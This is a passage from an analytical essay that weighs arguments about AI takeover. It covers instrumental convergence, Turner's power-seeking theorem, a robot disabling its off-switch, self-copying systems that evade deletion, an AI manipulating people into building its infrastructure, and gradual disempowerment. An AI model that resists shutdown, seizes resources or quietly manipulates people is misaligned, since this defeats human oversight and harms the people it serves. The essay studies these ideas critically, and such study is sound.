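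The danger of being switched off is a much stronger deterrent. Suppose the system could make a million videos with its own energy and would lose all of them if it failed. It would then choose between 1,000,050 videos for certain and a gamble on 1,050,000, so it would attempt the seizure only if its chance of success were above 95 per cent. Armstrong makes a similar exception for a system that expects to lose more by trying than it could gain.

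He also explains why relations between countries are a poor guide. Hardly any nation is better than another at everything, let alone 500 times better. Most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, and an invader would damage both and then have to win the people over. Governments also fear losses and have to persuade their own citizens to support a war. A superintelligence might face none of these restraints.

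Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove a more general result. They divide the universe into regions and imagine an agent that cares about what happens in only some of them. The agent can spend resources in any region, and some actions yield more resources than they use, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. People live in a region the agent is indifferent to. If resources from that region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best plans include taking them. This remains true if the agent cares slightly about the human region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

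In the paper's simplest example, each region is a row of ones and zeros. The agent can gain a unit of energy by burning a digit, which permanently spoils that digit, or spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. It wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about the human region, it burns every digit there except perhaps one, provided there are enough zeros elsewhere. If it cares about the human region, it fills that region with ones and burns what is left. This would be no better for people who wanted some other pattern.

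Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer several optimists. Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful systems would leave people alone. The model implies that the agent would take the Earth's resources too, however abundant resources were elsewhere, unless collecting them used more resources than it yielded. That is hard to believe, since a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser had argued that intelligent systems would cooperate in order to trade. In the model they do so only while trade brings in more than force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is reasonable to expect this if the system is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

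The theorem shows only that the agent would not leave the human region alone. Taxing people's output or enslaving them would also count as taking resources. The agent would choose whichever option brought in the most, so the result is compatible with Thompson's taxing ruler as well as with the destruction of humanity. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the consequences of every plan, and that actions in one region affect another only through the agent's own resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points to these special rules about regions and resources, but agrees that there is something right in the general idea that power helps with most goals.

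### Replacing people with better trading partners

Even a system that wanted to trade might not want to trade with people. In their survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that the case for peaceful trade assumes the system would lack either the will or the opportunity to eliminate humans and "replace them with a better trading partner". People do something similar when they clear a forest to build houses.

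Self-copying makes this argument much stronger, because the system could make the replacements itself. Ordinary conquerors need their subjects, since they cannot quickly produce another population that works harder and eats less. A self-copying system's new partner would be another copy with a robot, and the question is again whether *s* exceeds *T*.

A superintelligence might hold back from using force because its copies might not stay loyal. Thompson cites the economist Joshua Gans, who argued in 2018 that a paperclip-maximising system might decide against seizing everything because it could lose control of the AI systems it used to do so. Thompson sets this aside by assuming the system is strong enough to control its helpers. If that assumption is wrong, people might be safer partners than copies because they are weaker.

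Sotala and Yampolskiy also report a more hopeful view from the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks people should worry less about what AI systems value and more about whether they obey laws that protect property. James Miller compares this to retirement. Younger people could join together and take the wealth of retired people, who no longer produce anything, but they don't. Humanity might retire in the same way, with a small share of a much larger economy.

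The comparison has a weakness, since young people expect to be old one day and want the rule to protect them too, while a superintelligence would not expect to become human. It might still keep the rule if other AI systems relied on the same law and would treat an attack on human property as a threat to their own. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that respect for property would not be enough, because a much cleverer system could leave people with almost nothing through a series of legal but bad bargains.

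### Paying a system that needs nothing

Thompson has a separate answer for a self-sufficient system, which would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them as a by-product of its work. He suggests that people could pay it to do less damage. The reasoning comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose the system saves 10 by releasing waste heat into a river, which costs people downstream 50. Both sides gain if those people pay it 20 to cool the water first. Thompson argues that this also applies to very large harms, because people would try harder to find a way to pay.

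Trying harder would not give people more to pay with, and it is unclear what they could pay with at all, since the system in this case needs nothing they own. If they did have something it valued, it could take that thing and go on heating the river. Thompson's answer depends on the bargain costing little to define and enforce, but people who could enforce a bargain against a superintelligence would not be helpless. The system might also learn from being paid to threaten harm it would not otherwise have caused.

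The system could not seize people's promise not to sabotage its equipment or build a rival. It might cool the river in exchange for that promise, but only while people could still do enough damage to make their restraint worth the trade.

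## Whether such a system would try to take control

A system would face the choice between taxing people and seizing their land only if it sought more than it already had. Many AI researchers expect almost any capable system to seek more. They call this instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and survival.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. He argues that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources at other people's expense. Nobody would have to program this behaviour. The robot can't win games while it is off, a copy elsewhere could keep playing if someone destroyed the original, and more computing power would help it find better moves.

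### The argument and its premises

The argument that a superintelligence would try to take control needs four premises:

1. The system pursues goals over long periods, so it plans months or years ahead.
2. More resources help with most goals, and so does staying switched on.
3. The system's goals differ from what people want.
4. The system is able to act on its goals when people object.

Suppose the goal of the system in the data centre beside the town is to prove as many mathematical theorems as possible. It could prove more with more electricity, but the townspeople use some of the supply. They could also stop its work by shutting the data centre down. A system with the goal of composing symphonies would have the same two reasons to take over the power station. A system that answered one question and then stopped would have hardly any reason to, so the argument depends on the first premise.

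The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the second premise its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He paired it with an "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If he is right, making a system more intelligent would not by itself make it care about people.

Evidence for the third premise comes partly from mistakes in training. Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument, describes several in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Trainers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

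Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) expands the argument into six claims about the period to 2070: (1) powerful AI systems that pursue goals will become possible and affordable; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) well-aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over people; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith tries to avoid treating AI systems as perfect maximisers of a single quantity. He also puts less weight than some writers on one system dominating the world, since many systems could together disempower humanity.

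Thorstad objects that arguments of this kind conflate three claims: that power would be useful for an agent's goals, that the agent would pursue some power, and that it would want enough power to disempower everyone. Each claim can be true without the next. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Carlsmith's conclusion holds only if a system wants power and also cares too little about people to hold back.

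### Whether ambition comes from evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that fear of an AI takeover confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate. They trace the confusion to our ancestors, who were often violent primates among whom intelligence helped an individual gain status and have offspring. They argue that natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, but AI systems did not evolve and so can be intelligent without it. They also say that intelligence and dominance do not always go together even in animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, while males fight for mates. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

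The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch would raise its chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent. If doing so has no drawback, it is the robot's best plan, even if the robot has no survival instinct.

LeCun answered that nobody would be foolish enough to leave safeguards out of such a robot's goals. Suppose its makers give it 100 points for delivering the coffee and take away 5 for touching the switch. If the chance of a shutdown is 1 per cent, disabling the switch gains the robot 1 point on average and loses it 5, so it leaves the switch alone. But at 10 per cent it would gain 10 points on average and still lose only 5, so it would disable the switch. The safeguard works only if the penalty is larger than anything the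 robot could gain by disabling the switch. LeCun and Zador may well be right that AI lacks an animal's ambition, but their conclusion depends on designers getting the goals right, which contradicts the third premise.

Self-copying also weakens their point about evolution. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) observes that when people try to eradicate something that reproduces, the variants best at evading them leave the most descendants. This could produce systems that resist removal even if none ever reasoned that survival would serve its goals.

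This could happen quickly. In the earlier example of rented computers, deleting half of the copies each month kept their number steady. If a variant hides better and loses only a tenth of its copies, its numbers grow by a factor of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 a month. Starting from one copy among a million ordinary ones, the variant would outnumber them after two years.

But people still control most of the selection. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares AI with domestic animals, because developers decide which models to build and release, and customers want models that are helpful and harmless. The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes a similar view in *What Does AI Want?*, where he disputes a warning about "Evolvable AI" that three biologists and AI scholars published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Domestication better describes AI that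 companies train and sell, but it would not describe copies that spread on computers nobody was watching.

### Whether intelligence brings a will to power

The psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same case four years before LeCun and Zador, in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015). He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. He thinks people who fear a takeover are projecting the psychology of an "alpha male" onto machines. He adds that they rarely consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate.

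Pinker starts from nearly the same premise as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent's intelligence does not determine what it wants. Pinker concludes that an AI system need not want power, while Bostrom concludes that it need not want anything good for people and could then seek power as a means to its goals. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complain that Pinker argues against the idea that AI would lust for domination but never addresses instrumental convergence.

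He answers part of it in a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, where he says that a system that pursued only paperclips would be "artificially stupid" and that no advanced society would put it in charge of anything. In 2015 he also expected progress to be slow enough for engineers to learn from each version and add safeguards as a matter of common sense, as they do for table saws. The speed of progress since then has made that expectation much less reliable.

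Language models give the first part of his answer some support. Russell imagined a superintelligence that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused on moral grounds. He concludes that systems which understand language are much less likely to take a badly worded goal literally.

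However, a model's answer to an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do with real power. GPT-4o's answer shows that a system can know what people want, but a system with that knowledge could still act against it. People commit burglary knowing it is wrong, and some AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle this dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite LeCun, Zador and Pinker for the view that people fear power-seeking AI because they imagine machines as human. They prove, without assuming anything about instincts, that in many simplified worlds staying switched on is the best strategy for most possible goals.

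Their agent moves between a fixed number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number for how much the agent values being there. An optimal policy is a plan that collects as much reward as possible. A small decision tree shows the idea:

- The agent accepts shutdown and ends in state *O*, where it stays off for good.
- The agent stays on and then chooses one of three final states:
  - *A*, proving theorems
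  - *B*, composing symphonies
  - *C*, mapping the stars.

Suppose the agent cares only about which of the four final states it ends up in, and those states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown, *O*, has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so shutting down is best in a quarter of cases and staying on is best in the rest. If staying on led to 99 final states instead of three, shutdown would be best in only one case in a hundred.

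The proof starts with any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice. Exchanging the rewards of *O* and *A* makes staying on the best choice instead. Each function that favours shutdown produces a different function that favours staying on, so among all the rearrangements of a set of rewards, those that favour shutdown cannot outnumber those that favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. With *δ* again as the discount factor, their formula is:

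power of a state = ((1 − *δ*) / *δ*) × average of (*V* − *R*)

*V* is the most reward the agent can collect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less, and *R* is the reward for its current state, which it can no longer change. The average is taken over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as *δ* approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 in *O* and 3/4 once it has chosen to stay on, because the best of three random numbers averages 3/4.

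The result about shutdown applies to a completely patient agent, one that maximises its average reward over an endless future. An agent with a discount factor of 0 looks only one step ahead, and in this tree it would prefer shutdown as often as staying on. Turner and colleagues also apply the result to the video game *Pac-Man*. A player who dies is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes, so survival is the better choice under most reward functions, even ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

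### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about optimal plans in a finite world that the agent can see completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems rarely follow optimal plans, and that in most real tasks the agent can see only part of the world. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to these cases, but they have not proved it. They also conjecture that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They say they do not yet formally understand whether seeking power in their sense leads an agent to disempower others.

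Even in these simple worlds, seeking power is not always the best plan. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another leads to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often. This can happen if the first action leads to three destinations and the second is a shortcut to two of them. An agent that prefers earlier rewards would take the first action only if it favoured the third destination, which happens one time in three on average.

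Thorstad's most important objection is that "most" in the theorem refers to a count of reward functions, not to how likely training is to produce them. For example, he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would create more rearrangements that make him a criminal, without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

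Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Elstner, in an online discussion, agrees that the theorems describe what happens when someone selects from a collection of possible agents. He adds that later work by Victoria Krakovna points more directly towards particular trained agents seeking power.

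Thorstad also tries to show that the counting argument can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose designers replace the single off state *O* with a "Dreamland" of ten harmless states. The agent counts a different flock of sheep in each state and can never leave Dreamland. Ten of the thirteen final states are now in Dreamland, so by the same counting most reward functions would send the agent there. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see hardly any difference between counting sheep and being off. The reply is convincing, but it makes the result depend on what the agent cares about, which counting states cannot determine.

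Resisting shutdown also falls far short of ruling the world. A system whose goal was to save whales or help humanity would have reason to stay on, and its power in Turner's sense would grow with its ability to do those things. Thorstad concludes that the theorem might explain why a system that already aimed to take over would resist shutdown, but not why it would have that aim.

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, tests Bostrom's thesis by supposing that an agent's desires are completely random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the same desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but doubts that this would lead to disempowering humanity. Getting rid of people might close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. Gallow argues that predicting a dangerous grab for power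 requires assuming more about what the agent wants.

The critics have weakened the claim that almost any superintelligence would try to take over, but a narrower claim withstands their criticism. A system with large, long-term goals would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources. How far it went would depend on what else its training had led it to value. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems, for example, would have no other values to limit what it did.

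### Whether the system could trust its successors

A system seeking power would face a problem like the one people face with AI, because it would have to create helpers that might not stay loyal. Thompson set aside the argument that this problem could stop a takeover before it began, but Gans (2017) develops it in full in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*.

His model is a "jungle" in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Suppose there are ten groups of people, ranked from weakest to strongest, each with 10 units of resources. A paperclip-making AI can use resources to become strong enough to rob the next group. If each step takes less than 10 units, it will go on until it has robbed them all. If the seventh step takes 12 units and later ones take more, it will stop after six. The AI starts with nothing, so it must also be able to take the first step without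 using any resources.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that it can become more powerful only through an AI that specialises in gaining power. Such a specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take all the resources for its own purposes, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the specialist on. It will still create research AIs, because they cannot take its resources. Since it lacks the power to take resources from others, it has to trade for them, and Gans concludes that its existence cannot make people worse off.

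Even if the rest of the argument is right, the last step doesn't follow, because an AI that only traded could still drive up the price of land and food until people without property were worse off.

Gans considers two ways his argument might fail. First, the paperclip AI might program the specialist to hand over any power it gains. He doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be certain that its job was over and would keep gathering power in case its maker needed more. Second, an AI might improve itself while keeping its original goals, without creating a separate agent. Gans accepts that this would bring back the danger of a takeover, and he leaves open whether an AI could do it.

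His proof also treats betrayal as certain, but a real system would have to estimate the risk. Suppose it can make 100 paperclips a year alone and 1,000 with the help of a loyal specialist, and that *p* is the chance that the specialist keeps everything. Creating the specialist gives the higher average output if:

(1 − *p*) × 1,000 > 100

This holds for any *p* below 0.9, so a system that cared only about the average number of paperclips would accept an 89 per cent chance of losing everything. If the specialist raised output by only a tenth, the system would refuse at any risk above about 9 per cent.

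An AI that makes exact copies of itself avoids much of the difficulty of controlling what it creates. By Gans's definition, a control problem arises only if the new AI has different interests from its creator and more power. A copy of a paperclip-maximising AI has the same interests as the original and no more power. Self-copying most easily gives an AI power through numbers, and a thousand copies working together might be strong enough to overpower people. Gans's model excludes this kind of power because it rules out coalitions.

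Whether copies have the same interests depends on how their goal refers to them. If each copy's goal is to keep its own reward counter as high as possible, two identical copies will compete for the same electricity. Their interests may also diverge as they learn different things. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), Omohundro expects systems to spread copies of themselves widely as protection, but thinks each copy will still try to preserve itself because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

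Some philosophers doubt that a rational system would need to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that dropping a goal isn't irrational, because the agent no longer has the goal it would be failing to pursue. But a system that wants paperclips today can foresee that a successor without that goal will make fewer, so it has a reason to prevent the change now. This fits the bias towards keeping desires that Gallow found.

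Copying itself is therefore a fairly safe way for a power-seeking system to grow in numbers, while creating a cleverer successor remains risky. A system that expected people to switch it off soon anyway would be more willing to take that risk, since it would have less to lose.

### Subjects or resources

None of this shows that a system that took control would want people to rule over. The means that Omohundro and Bostrom describe include survival, computing power and money. People would be useful in the same way only if they could do something for the system. The chess robot in Omohundro's later essay would want money to hire chess tutors, but would have no reason to hire them once it played better than any tutor.

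An animal that seeks dominance needs others below it to have status. If LeCun, Zador and Pinker are right that AI would lack this drive, a superintelligence would get no satisfaction from being obeyed, which removes one possible motive for keeping humans as slaves. Their argument gives much less reason to rule out humans being displaced, since a system with no interest in status could still want a town's electricity.

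The essay *What Would Power-Seeking Misaligned AGI Actually Do?* questions the further assumption that such a system would use its power against people at all. Gallow's point about options is one possible reason it would not. A system unsure of its future needs might keep some people alive in case they turned out to be useful. It would still have to stop them from switching it off or building a rival, but locking them out of the data centre might be enough, and would be much easier than making them work there.

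## Subordination without forced labour

A superintelligence has no reason to force people who already do what it wants. Stock imagines an AI of only middling ability working out how to use humanity. If it gave orders, people might revolt, and although it could put the revolt down, they might first do some damage with their nuclear weapons. It would do better to let them believe that it serves them and that everything it wants is their own idea. It would then have them build power stations and chip plants, dig up rare earths (a job too messy for robots), install monitors everywhere, and give it control of their weapons.

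Stock's evidence is that people already do all this. Many spend their working lives building server farms and improving AI, some neglect their families to do it, and countries spend trillions of dollars on it. People use AI to scan their communications and are adapting their weapons to be controlled by AI.

A simpler explanation for these facts is that customers pay for what the servers do. People built railways just as eagerly, though railways cannot plan. Stock's evidence does suggest that if a future system had such a plan, much of the work would already be under way, and that construction alone would not reveal the plan.

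Stock doesn't think any of this dooms humanity. He argues that people and AI hardly compete, because people live in a thin, wet film on the Earth's surface while AI does best in a cold vacuum and would prefer space. People's needs are also small beside the energy available to an advanced civilisation. A superintelligence that killed everyone would have to feel no gratitude, have no curiosity about its makers and begrudge people even the little they need.

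The argument about space is weak for the near future, because all chip plants and power stations are on Earth. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an indifferent agent takes nearby resources even when resources are plentiful elsewhere.

Stock also describes how a superintelligence could get rid of people if it wanted to. It would wait a hundred years while people put AI into every vehicle, home and power grid and trained robots to run the factories and prepare the food. Then it would switch itself off everywhere at once. He finds the motive hard to imagine, but the story shows how dependence could reverse. At the start the system needs people to build its power stations, and by the end people cannot feed themselves without the system. It could then get what it wanted by threatening to stop work.

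### Dependence that people choose

Milder dependence can also weaken people's control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch an AI system off, but find it harder and harder to do so because they have no workable alternative. Their control depends largely on whether they could, in practice, go back to working without the system. Shutting down the data centre would harm the townspeople much less, for example, if the waterworks had kept its old controls and a few people who could use them.

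Some people already defer heavily to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. Some users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others had it write all their romantic messages and sent them word for word, and a few later regretted it.

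Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also rated these cases above average. Sharma and colleagues caution that the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. They also mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what users did afterwards. The high ratings are the most worrying result, because companies train their models on ratings like these and could end up rewarding deference.

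### How institutions could stop needing people

As people come to depend on AI, institutions may stop needing them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence in this way, even if no AI system sets out to take it. They observe that economies, cultures and governments broadly give people what they want, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But they think the more important reason is that these institutions have always needed human work and thought to run. The effect of this need is easy to miss because nobody has seen the institutions run without people.

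The economy is the clearest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Firms make what people want largely because people earn money by working. If AI does the work, that money goes elsewhere. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose business to firms that don't. Students and employers will also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which will make people less useful and speed up their replacement.

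Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In an invented example of how the first can lead to the second, the human economy starts at 99 and grows by 3 per cent a year, while a separate AI economy starts at 1 and grows by 50 per cent a year.

| Year | Human economy | AI economy | Human share |
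|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99 per cent |
| 10 | 133 | 58 | 70 per cent |
| 15 | 154 | 438 | 26 per cent |
| 20 | 179 | 3,325 | 5 per cent |

After twenty years people are 81 per cent richer and may not notice that anything is wrong. But total output has risen 35-fold. If farmland rents have also risen 35-fold, people who own no land can rent only about a nineteenth as much of it as before.

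*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar split in an economic model. The AI economy becomes more self-contained and takes all the gains from faster growth, while the human share gradually vanishes. Inequality among people may eventually fall, so a government that tracked only that measure might think things were improving.

Culture has depended on people too. Beliefs that destroyed the communities holding them usually died out with those communities, which has limited how harmful beliefs can become. If AI systems produce most of the writing, music and argument, and increasingly pass it to each other, a belief could spread even while it ruined people. Kulveit and colleagues give the mild example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts online,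 later models learned from those posts, and a short prompt can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of more responsive states to this need. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd and whose families live among the people they police. AI could generate the revenue and do the surveillance and policing. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones.

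Countries that live on oil income instead of taxes are the closest present comparison. *Position* (2026), which argues for "token taxes" on AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where the state doesn't tax its citizens' wages, supports many of them generously and gives them no vote on who rules. A government that lived on AI revenue might likewise keep its people in comfort without listening to them.

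The comparison also raises a problem for token taxes, which would give governments the kind of income that makes citizens unnecessary. *Position* therefore urges governments to pass such laws while they still have an incentive to care about their citizens.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, government and culture can do harm as easily as good. A healthy government might restrain the economy, and a healthy culture might restrain the government, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to sway both government policy and public attitudes.

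A remedy in one area can also move the problem to another. Suppose the town's electricians lose their jobs and the government supports them with taxes on the data centre. Their income is safe for now, but the government no longer needs their taxes, so they lose influence over it, and their dependence on its payments gives it power over them. Laws that gave the state power to protect human culture from AI would have a similar drawback, because the state could use the same power to silence its critics.

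*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a related spiral inside government. Officials begin to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they hand decisions to AI. People then get out of practice at making those decisions and can no longer tell when to challenge the AI, so handing over more looks sensible.

### Whether everyone would lose power

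Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, accepts much of this argument as it applies to ordinary people but doubts that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that some people would still own capital when human wages disappeared. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to those owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies might push their pay down to their running costs, and governments could tax anything left over.

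Davidson argues similarly that people with money would still choose what to watch and read even if AI produced all culture. He also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the United States, China and the leading AI companies would lose control while truthful, superintelligent advisers were warning them about it. He guesses that a world where alignment works but everybody loses power is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

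His argument about ownership is convincing for a while, but it makes people's survival depend on whoever enforces property rights. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, a pensioner who loses his pension may have no other income and starve. Rapid growth can also leave established owners behind. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

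Davidson also makes the best case he can for the view he criticises, and finds it more persuasive than he expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Their AI systems don't seek power but spend some resources on pointless projects of their own. People who give these systems more freedom get ahead of their neighbours and come to believe that an AI's wish to make paperclips is as good as any other. Those who object use AI less, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. Everyone could lose power this way, even though each person gained by joining in.

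Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such stories include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to upheaval. He also argues that people act on what they expect, as when depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major conflict before the AI existed, and events could then take a different course.

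English history partly supports Jedlička. The country still collects taxes in the king's name, although he no longer decides how to spend them. But earlier kings lost that power through conflict, during which Charles I was executed and James II fled abroad.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect the same pressures to weaken it. The two views may apply at different times. Strikes would do less damage as human work became a smaller part of the economy, which happens in Restrepo's model. People would therefore have the most power to resist early on, when they had the least evidence that they needed to.

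Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, asks whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad. The aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. But the aristocrats' descendants became citizens with the same rights as everyone else, and nobody has shown that humans would have equal standing among AI systems.

### The protection that comes from being needed

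If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions treat people well, useful work gives people some protection even from a hostile ruler. Thompson's slave-owning system would keep its workers healthy because it needed their labour. It would have no such reason to look after people it supported but did not put to work. It would also have to let the town's electricians near its substations, where they could do damage.

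Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the most murderous governments in history relied on people. That reliance left people with some influence and eventually brought down regimes that could not meet their population's basic needs. A ruler that did not need people would not face that limit.

None of this makes forced labour desirable, and the protection is weak for workers a ruler can easily replace. Caribbean sugar planters worked many slaves to death while they could buy more from Africa.

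### Minsky's pets

A superintelligence might also look after people because it liked having them around. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in a 1970 *Life* article by Brad Darrach about the early robot Shakey that "if we're lucky," computers "might decide to keep us as pets." He also said that once computers took control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it.

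In the Gresham College lecture *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, Jones (2026) considers what such a life would be like. His two dogs have good food, healthcare and affection, but he controls their surroundings. In his account, their wolf ancestors came to the campfire by choice, for warmth and scraps, and over generations their descendants gave up freedom for comfort. He suggests that people might do the same with AI that orders their groceries, monitors their health and arranges their social lives.

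Other pets depend on their owners to different degrees. A cat accepts help but can go out through the flap and ignore its owner, while a fish stays healthy only as long as somebody maintains the tank. Jones would prefer technology that people can refuse. He describes a project at Swansea University that gave older people data about their own home lives to interpret for themselves, rather than using the data to monitor their decline.

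### Sparrow's argument against a kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that even the luckiest version of Minsky's future would be slavery. His argument has three premises:

1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if nobody uses that power.
2. Power over people is arbitrary unless they can challenge how someone uses it and stop them.
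3. People could not stop a superintelligence, because it could outwit any attempt to limit its power.

It follows that people living under a superintelligence would be unfree however well it treated them. Sparrow takes the first two premises from Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as not being at anyone's mercy. People who worry about superintelligence commonly assume the third. Sparrow therefore thinks they are wrong to concentrate on making AI friendly. He concludes that if the danger is real, people have strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

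By Sparrow's definition, a lapdog is a slave even though its owner wants no labour from it, so his argument also applies to people whom a system keeps without making them work.

Someone could reject the first premise and say that people are free as long as nobody actually stops them doing what they want. Sparrow answers with what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People who knew that a superintelligence could turn on them would try to please it, as pets try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans. This would harm them even if the system never interfered, but only if they doubted that it would always be kind. If they were certain of its kindness, they would have no reason to flatter it, and they would be slaves only by the first premise's definition of freedom.

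Designers might try to provide that certainty by building a system that could never want to harm people. Sparrow doubts that they could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a system with that limit would count as a genuine agent. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous if it was wrong about what is good for people.

Davidson's view of control is almost the opposite of Sparrow's. Davidson thinks people are selfish and often incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. The two could agree about the facts and still disagree about how much freedom matters. Sparrow allows that people might sometimes have good reason to become an AI's pets, but says they should regard this as a threat. Someone who would otherwise starve could accept all three of Sparrow's premises and still choose to become a pet.

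The second premise may also prove too much. Sparrow says that the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, but unarmed citizens have little chance against a modern army determined to fight. The government's need for soldiers who will obey and workers who will turn up is what usually protects them. If so, republican freedom already depends on rulers needing people, and it would weaken as AI replaced those soldiers and workers, even before anyone built a superintelligence.

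### Whether enforceable rules would make people free

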